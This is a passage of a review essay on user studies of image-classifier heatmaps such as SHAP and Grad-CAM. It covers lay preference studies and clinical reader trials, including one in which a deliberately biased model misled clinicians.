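The 2017 SHAP paper included two user studies, but neither used images. Lundberg and Lee gave online workers short verbal problems and asked them to divide the credit for a result. One problem was the story about three men and a $5 prize. In the other, 30 people learned that a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither.

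For a patient with both symptoms, adding the fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, and adding it after the cough lowers the score from 5 to 2. The average of +5 and −3 is 1, so the fever's Shapley value is 1, and the cough's is the same. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common human answer with the values from SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, and SHAP's values were the closest to it.

This is what they meant by consistency with human intuition. They assumed that a good explanation should match the one a person who understands the model would give, so they told participants the whole rule. Someone looking at a heatmap instead has the attributions and is trying to work out the rule. People may find Shapley's way of sharing credit fair and still learn little from a heatmap based on it.

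The paper's one test on images involved no participants. It used SHAP and other methods to choose which pixels to remove from a handwritten 8 so that a network would classify it as a 3, and measured how much the network's output changed.

### Dropped after a pilot

Nguyen and colleagues tried SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients in a pilot study before asking 320 lay people to judge a classifier's labels. They dropped all three because the maps were too noisy to be useful to people. They cite the 2017 paper for SHAP but don't say which version they used.

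The rejected version of SHAP was probably one that gives every pixel its own value, such as Gradient SHAP, since the other two rejected methods also do this. Kernel SHAP on 50 superpixels produces 50 flat patches of colour, which may be wrong or hard to interpret but don't look like scattered dots. The pilot is weak evidence against SHAP in general because the researchers report no scores from it. It helps explain why one of the most careful studies of heatmaps includes no results for SHAP.

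### Choosing the best classifier

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people which of three networks was the most accurate. The networks were a Swin Transformer (which labelled 84.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly), VGG-16 (71.6 per cent) and AlexNet (56.5 per cent). Participants saw five pictures to which all three networks gave the same labels, so only the heatmaps differed. Each person saw heatmaps from one method (SHAP, Grad-CAM, LIME or integrated gradients), so there were about 15 people per method.

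The explanation method made a large difference (p < 0.001), and people chose best with Grad-CAM maps. With LIME maps, two of the groups started at 36 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

The study wasn't designed to compare Grad-CAM with SHAP, although Grad-CAM did clearly better in it. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether people could understand a heatmap that contained useful information. They therefore picked pictures for which the more accurate networks had the more reasonable maps, ones that marked several distinctive features of the object and little else. Each method's result depends on how clearly its maps of these pictures separated the three networks. The selection also guaranteed that people who preferred the most reasonable-looking map would be right. Outside the experiment, a network that relies on a shortcut can also have a reasonable-looking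 map.

The study's main purpose was to test a chatbot that answers questions about heatmaps. People who talked to it improved more than people who spent 15 minutes rereading the explanations. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to come from reading the maps, and a better introduction could reduce it.

Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022), in *Responsibility*, came closer to testing simulatability by asking online workers to guess an image classifier's prediction. They compared SHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME with explanations that show training pictures. Their own method records how much each training picture changes each of the network's weights. To explain a prediction, it finds the most active weight and shows the training picture that changed that weight most. They concluded that these pictures can improve people's accuracy, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that similar training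 pictures helped more than Grad-CAM on ImageNet.

### Which maps people prefer

The largest of the five studies is a survey in *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues, 2024). It asked 165 people, 71 per cent of whom had a background in AI, to rate several kinds of explanation from 1 to 7. Participants read a short description of each method and saw its explanations of the same four pictures, all of which a VGG-16 network had classified correctly. The SHAP maps came from the SHAP package's Gradient Explainer, which works pixel by pixel. The last column is the researchers' own method, which shows what the network picks out at several layers and adds labels written by people.

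| Average rating | SHAP | LIME | Grad-CAM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 4.95 | 4.80 | 5.99 | 5.92 |
| Useful | 4.87 | 4.96 | 5.91 | 5.92 |
| Trustworthy | 4.66 | 4.56 | 5.62 | 5.74 |
| Informative | 4.14 | 4.00 | 5.02 | 5.82 |
| Satisfying | 4.18 | 4.39 | 5.57 | 5.83 |

SHAP scored about 0.9 to 1.4 points below Grad-CAM on every question. With 165 participants, gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance, although the study used only four pictures. But the participants only gave opinions, and they never saw a wrong prediction. Under those conditions, a map that stays on the object will look trustworthy whether or not it is faithful to the model.

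Rashid and colleagues got a different result with another version of SHAP. They asked 20 graduate students with some training in machine learning to rank four maps by how much each helped them understand a ResNet-50's prediction. The students did this for four pictures (a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench) without knowing which method made which map.

| Map | Ranked first | Average rank |
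|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition SHAP | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT clearly beat Partition SHAP (p < 0.001), but its lead over Grad-CAM was marginally significant (p = 0.079). The students said they liked its maps for being crisp and having little noise.

The two SHAP methods ranked first and last, even though both could run the same classifier up to 1,000 times. They differ mainly in where they divide the image. Because that was enough to change the ranking so much, a study of one version is little guide to how people would respond to another. People may also prefer crisp outlines even when the classifier doesn't use them.

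### Naming the object from the marked region

In 2026, Prabhakaran and colleagues ran the most detailed study of SHAP maps so far, for MorphoSHAP, which uses shapes found by brightness as its segments. They recruited 43 people from seven countries and used 150 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. Because many ImageNet classes are obscure, they added a familiar category to each label, as in "Schipperke (Dog)".

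Each participant saw 20 photographs, five for each of four methods. For each photograph, they saw a heatmap next to a masked version that showed only the most important region, then answered "What is this object?" by choosing one of four classes or "Not sure". For MorphoSHAP, the visible region was the shape with the highest attribution. For the other methods, it was the highest-scoring pixels, up to the same total area, so that no method could do better by revealing more of the photograph.

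The last column gives the methods' scores on the automatic insertion test for a ResNet-50 and ImageNet pictures:

| Method | Objects named correctly | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 0.705 |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 0.881 |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 0.802 |
| Partition SHAP | 81.6% | 0.869 |

The differences in naming were significant overall (p < 0.01), but that test doesn't show which methods differed. With a little over 200 answers per method, the two-point difference between Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP could easily be due to chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues also describe MorphoSHAP as the fastest for people to use, with a median of 6.78 seconds per picture, although the differences in time were not significant.

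They call this task forward simulation, a term that normally means predicting a model's output. But participants had to identify the true class of the photograph, not predict the classifier's answer. The task therefore measures plausibility, and a map that showed only the snow behind a wolf would do badly on it, even if the classifier had relied on that snow.

The task does show whether a region contains enough for a person to recognise the object, much as the insertion test shows whether it contains enough for the classifier. The two tests can rank methods differently. Grad-CAM had the lowest insertion score of the four methods on all three classifiers in the paper, yet people named the most objects from its regions.

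In the second task, participants saw the whole photograph with its correct label and all four heatmaps. They picked the one or two heatmaps that gave "the clearest and most accurate explanation". They chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1 per cent of trials, ShapBPT in 24.6 per cent and Grad-CAM in 15.2 per cent, although Grad-CAM's regions had been the easiest to recognise.

The instructions may have contributed to that. They told people to choose maps that marked the relevant pixels without being too broad, which counts against Grad-CAM's soft blobs. People also couldn't judge whether a map was accurate in the sense of being faithful to the classifier, because they saw the correct label rather than the classifier's answer. They could only compare each map with their own idea of what matters in the picture.

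Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports 976 trials, but 43 people with 20 photographs each make 860, and the supplement lists 42 people. The three preference shares add up to 99.9 per cent, which leaves almost nothing for Partition SHAP, even though its map was on the screen and people could choose two. The preference for MorphoSHAP is probably too large for these inconsistencies to explain, but the exact percentages are doubtful.

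### Reading a map in two colours

A Grad-CAM map has one scale, from no evidence for the class to the most. SHAP values can also be negative, so SHAP maps usually show segments that raised the class score in red and segments that lowered it in blue. This can confuse people used to Grad-CAM, because many Grad-CAM overlays use a rainbow scale on which blue means close to zero, while deep blue on a SHAP map marks some of the most influential parts of the picture.

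SHAP's second colour, blue, marks evidence against a class, which Grad-CAM discards. Rashid and colleagues used SHAP to explain a network that detects brown hair in photographs of faces. The network correctly classified a person with black hair as not having brown hair, and the SHAP values over the hair were negative. The blue patch on the hair therefore marks the reason for the classification, and a reader who looks only for red would miss it.

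To read such a patch correctly, people need to know which class the map explains and what baseline it uses. Blue snow on a "husky" map means that showing the snow instead of the baseline lowered the "husky" score on average. It doesn't mean that the snow raised the "wolf" score, which would have to be checked on a map for "wolf".

Readers also have to add up the colours. Suppose the "husky" score is 1 for the empty picture and 4 for the full one. The dog's face contributes +3, a patch of snow −2, and 40 background segments +0.05 each. The background adds 2 in total, as much as the snow takes away, but each segment is so pale that most people would ignore it.

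The size of the segments can mislead in another way. Partition SHAP and ShapBPT divide a block's value equally among its pixels, so a block of 4,000 pixels with a value of 1.0 gets 0.00025 per pixel, while a block of 1,000 pixels with a value of 0.5 gets 0.0005. The smaller block appears twice as strong although it contributed half as much. If the software instead colours each segment by its total value, as is common with Kernel SHAP on superpixels, the larger block appears stronger. A viewer therefore needs to know how the map assigns colour.

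Pixel-by-pixel versions make the signs even harder to use, because red and blue dots often lie side by side. Rashid and colleagues ignored the signs of the Gradient Explainer's values in their automatic tests because this gave better scores. A map without signs is easier to read, but readers can't tell evidence for the class from evidence against it.

The survey and the two preference studies didn't test whether people understood any of this. Participants only had to give ratings, rankings or the name of an object, which they could have done even if they thought blue meant "unimportant".

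Studies of SHAP bar charts for tabular data can't replace tests with images. Each bar in such a chart has a name, such as "age" or "blood pressure", and its length and direction show the SHAP value. Image segments have no names, so viewers first have to decide what a red patch stands for. MorphoSHAP's named shapes come closest to a bar chart, but its user study tested only the heatmaps and masked photographs.

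## Do heatmaps help clinicians read medical images?

A radiologist knows what pneumonia looks like on a chest X-ray and where it usually appears, and can check a heatmap against that knowledge. Most participants in the experiments described so far had no such knowledge. If heatmaps can help people catch a classifier's mistakes, trained clinicians should be among the most likely to benefit.

### Do the maps mark the disease?

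In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps with radiologists on chest X-rays. They tested seven methods on ten common conditions, such as lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. They measured how much the highlighted area overlapped with a radiologist's outline of the disease, and also used the pointing game. All seven methods consistently did worse than radiologists, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*, and the researchers concluded that heatmaps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the radiologists, though the gap was widest on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

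Grad-CAM has trouble with small findings partly because its grid is coarse. A chest X-ray is about 35 centimetres wide, so each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers a square roughly 5 centimetres across. A nodule 1 centimetre across fills about 3 per cent of that square. Even if a map marked only the correct cell, its overlap with the nodule would be about 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match.

Some later studies report much better results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), Grad-CAM maps of 912 CT images had an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines of the lesions, and the map's highest point lay on the lesion 91 per cent of the time. The few lesions the maps missed were mostly tiny or faint, which fits the earlier finding.

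*PulmoX-Net* (2026) used a more lenient test. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays and judged that 95 per cent at least partly matched the expected location of the abnormality. But the classifier had labelled all 100 X-rays correctly, so the review can't show what the maps look like when the classifier is wrong.

Panboonyuen's study of lung CT scans compared Grad-CAM maps from five networks trained on 1,190 slices from 110 patients. The networks were about equally accurate, at 83 to 89 per cent, but their maps differed a lot. The maps from ViT-B/16 marked the tumours precisely, those from the two ResNets showed diffuse patches, and those from EfficientNet-B0 marked some tumours and missed others. The maps from DenseNet-161 often highlighted the edges of the image, although the network was 88 per cent accurate.

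These descriptions come from looking at ten slices. The paper defines numerical scores for localisation, faithfulness and stability but reports no values, so it gives no measurements to support its conclusion that Grad-CAM is less faithful for the transformer.

### Is the map wrong, or the classifier?

When a heatmap misses the disease, either the classifier used the disease and the map failed to show it, or the classifier used something else. Grad-CAM's map probably failed in this way on the CT scan where it marked the heart and HiResCAM marked the lungs. The COVID-19 classifiers that had learned quirks of their data did use something else.

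Panboonyuen suspects that DenseNet-161 had learned a shortcut at the edges of the slices. But a cell near the edge may also contain evidence about a tumour further in, and a heatmap can't show which explanation is right.

Hiding the tumour and running the classifier again would help show whether the classifier used it. If the "malignant" score drops sharply, the classifier was using the tumour and the map missed it. If the score barely changes, the classifier either was not using the tumour or had enough evidence elsewhere, and hiding the edges as well could show which. The choice of what replaces the hidden tissue also matters, because a black hole in a lung looks abnormal and could affect the score.

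Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines tests the map and the classifier together. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located disease better when the classifier was more confident, so some of the misses may have been errors by the classifier rather than the map. The difference matters to doctors because a map that misrepresents what the classifier used could lead them to reject a correct answer, while a map that correctly shows the classifier relying on a shortcut gives them a reason to doubt its answer.

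### A classifier that judged patients by their age

In a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice such a warning. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and asked each to read nine short case descriptions (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

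The clinicians assessed the first two vignettes without AI to set a baseline. The next six came with an AI model's ratings for the three diagnoses, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps with the AI's ratings. The researchers used a standard model for three of the six AI vignettes and a deliberately biased model for the other three.

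One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Another did the same for heart failure when the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and a third made biased predictions about COPD. A copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah shows that each clinician saw biased predictions for only one of the three diagnoses and standard predictions for the other two.

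The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the heatmaps that researchers intended to make a model's bias obvious. They had trained the model to predict age and then presented it as a pneumonia detector. For a patient who did not have pneumonia, the heatmap therefore highlights bones outside the lungs, as it should when a classifier relies on a shortcut.

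| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out useful protection, but it does rule out anything close to full protection. Without heatmaps, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases that patients didn't have, and heatmaps did little to improve this.

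Adding heatmaps to the standard model produced a gain of about 1.5 points, which is also small compared with the uncertainty. The estimated benefit was slightly larger for the biased model, so the table does not show that heatmaps help with good models and fail with bad ones. There was no sign in the trial that heatmaps made over-reliance worse.

This result is harder to dismiss than most failures of heatmaps because the maps contained the right information. Jabbour and colleagues had expected clinicians to notice that the model was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray and to ignore its advice. Clinicians may not have done so because they had to work out that the coloured bones had influenced the rating, that bone density is a sign of age, and that the diagnosis was therefore based on age. Some may have thought the map was just imprecise, a reasonable guess about many real heatmaps.

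The trial has limits. It was an online survey, and the participants were fairly young (the median age was 34). None were radiologists, who might understand the heatmaps better. The vignettes without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the baseline. That doesn't affect the comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps, because the researchers assigned them to those groups at random.

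### Separating the map from the answer

Many other studies compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who see both an AI's answer and a heatmap. Any improvement may come entirely from the answer. To find out what the heatmap adds, researchers also need a group or a stage in which clinicians see only the answer.

In the study of 912 CT images, three radiologists read the images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they read about 25 per cent faster. But they had already seen the images once, and the heatmaps also showed them where the AI may have found something. The result is good evidence that such a system can draw attention to overlooked lesions, but not that radiologists benefit from knowing why the classifier gave its answer.

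*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 studies. Of the 34 studies that directly measured clinicians' decisions, 23 reported a benefit.

However, the review counts a study of 35 neurosurgeons among those 23. They read 25 brain MRI scans in three stages and were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when SmoothGrad heatmaps were added. The prediction therefore added 5.2 points and the heatmaps only 0.8, a gain that was not statistically significant and may partly reflect a third look at the scan. When the heatmaps led neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31 per cent of the time.

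Other reader studies in the review found no added benefit. Colour-coded heatmaps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists who already had the AI's predictions. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians were most accurate when they saw only the simplest form of AI advice, and became less accurate as the researchers added maps of the tumour's location and further detail.

In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants diagnosed genetic conditions from photographs of faces, first alone and then with AI. To isolate the effect of the explanations, one group saw only the AI's predictions and probabilities, while the other also saw heatmaps and a relevance score for each region of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their overall diagnostic performance.

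### A heatmap before the diagnosis

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, reversed the usual order by showing the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis. They asked 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students whether X-rays of arms and hands showed a fracture or other abnormality. Participants answered without help, then with a Grad-CAM map, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

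| | No AI | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, students | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Abnormal, radiographers | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |
| Normal, students | 39.9% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Normal, radiographers | 49.2% | 52.2% | 49.9% |

On abnormal examinations, accuracy averaged over the two groups fell from 65.9 to 57.6 per cent after they saw the heatmap, a significant drop, and rose to 72.4 per cent after they saw the diagnosis. Most of the drop came from the students, who also said more often than the radiographers that the heatmap had changed their minds (23.5 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent).

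The order may have made the heatmap hard to use, because participants didn't yet know whether the AI had classified the bone as abnormal. A rescaled map can look just as red when the AI assigns a very low probability of abnormality as when it assigns a high one, so someone who saw no colour on a suspicious spot might have abandoned a correct answer.

The later rise is also hard to attribute to the AI's diagnosis alone. Participants judged the heatmaps one image at a time, but they saw all the images of the limb again before they got the diagnosis, and a second view can show a fracture that isn't visible in the first. Viewing conditions were also poor, with about 43 per cent of participants using a mobile phone. The published totals are inconsistent. The two groups' correct answers after the heatmap add up to 362, but the combined figure is given as 383. The study is reasonable evidence against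 showing a heatmap without the diagnosis it explains, but it is weaker evidence of how well heatmaps work in hospitals.

### Explanations that did help

The clearest positive result comes from dermatology, with a different kind of explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified photographs each. In the first phase, the dermatologists saw the AI's diagnosis with each photograph. In the second, they saw the same photographs and diagnoses with an explanation added, which named a feature that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and marked where it was. The classifier had learned these features from dermatologists' annotations.

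Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (p = 0.013), a small effect. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

Everyone saw the explanations second, so part of the gain could come from seeing the photographs again. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely, because earlier research found that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. The participants could still have improved generally with practice. Some of the gain may also come from their agreeing more often with a classifier that was usually right. In the cases with eye-tracking data, agreement rose from 85.5 to 87.4 per cent.

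The explanation shown to dermatologists named the feature in the marked region, which a Grad-CAM map doesn't do. This fits Colin and colleagues' account of why heatmaps failed with the foxes, but the melanoma study can't confirm that account because no group saw the marked regions without the text.

Studies of prostate MRI had similar results but were very small. In one, ten radiologists found attribution maps hard to interpret and poorly placed. A companion study with ten readers found no improvement in detecting lesions. In a third study, seven radiologists did better with interactive explanations based on clinical concepts. Ud Din and colleagues also favour explanations that show examples, such as similar cases or an altered image that would get a different diagnosis. Their main evidence is a study of 118 people who preferred altered images to two kinds of heatmap. The participants were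 not medical experts, so the study is weak evidence of what clinicians would do.

The evidence for or against any of these methods is weak. The median study in the review had ten participants, and only eight studies had a low risk of bias by the reviewers' criteria. No study had more than 118 participants, so the review can't have included the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which is several times larger.

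### Expertise, stakes and time pressure

Unlike lay participants, clinicians can often reach a diagnosis without the AI, which should make them harder to mislead. Experience may help, since students changed their answers more than qualified radiographers did. But Chanda and colleagues found no link between years of experience and how much dermatologists gained from explanations. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues shows that clinicians who know where pneumonia appears may still accept a diagnosis based on bones.

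Even specialists in reading images seem to have trouble using explanations to catch an AI's mistakes. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numbers made them rely less on wrong AI suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty attribution method can't account for the result. An eye-tracking study found that physicians paid no more attention to heatmaps when the AI's advice was unsafe. In a small study whose explanations included SHAP, ten clinicians followed the AI 86 per cent of the time, even on cases chosen because it was wrong.

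Clinicians' opinions of heatmaps, like lay people's, are a poor guide to the heatmaps' effects. In the review, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust reported an increase. But when researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output, the doctors often understood less than they thought.

Most of these experiments also lack the pressures of a clinic, where a missed cancer can be fatal and a doctor may have only minutes for each patient. High stakes could make doctors examine a heatmap more carefully, but time pressure could make them ignore it or accept the AI's answer without checking. In one study from the review, 45 emergency physicians used an accurate AI with Grad-CAM during routine work on chest X-rays for COVID-19, and it did not change their diagnoses. Another prospective study with Grad-CAM reported significantly better diagnoses at three centres. The review does not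 report the heatmap's effect separately for either study, so it remains unclear whether doctors at work use the heatmap at all.
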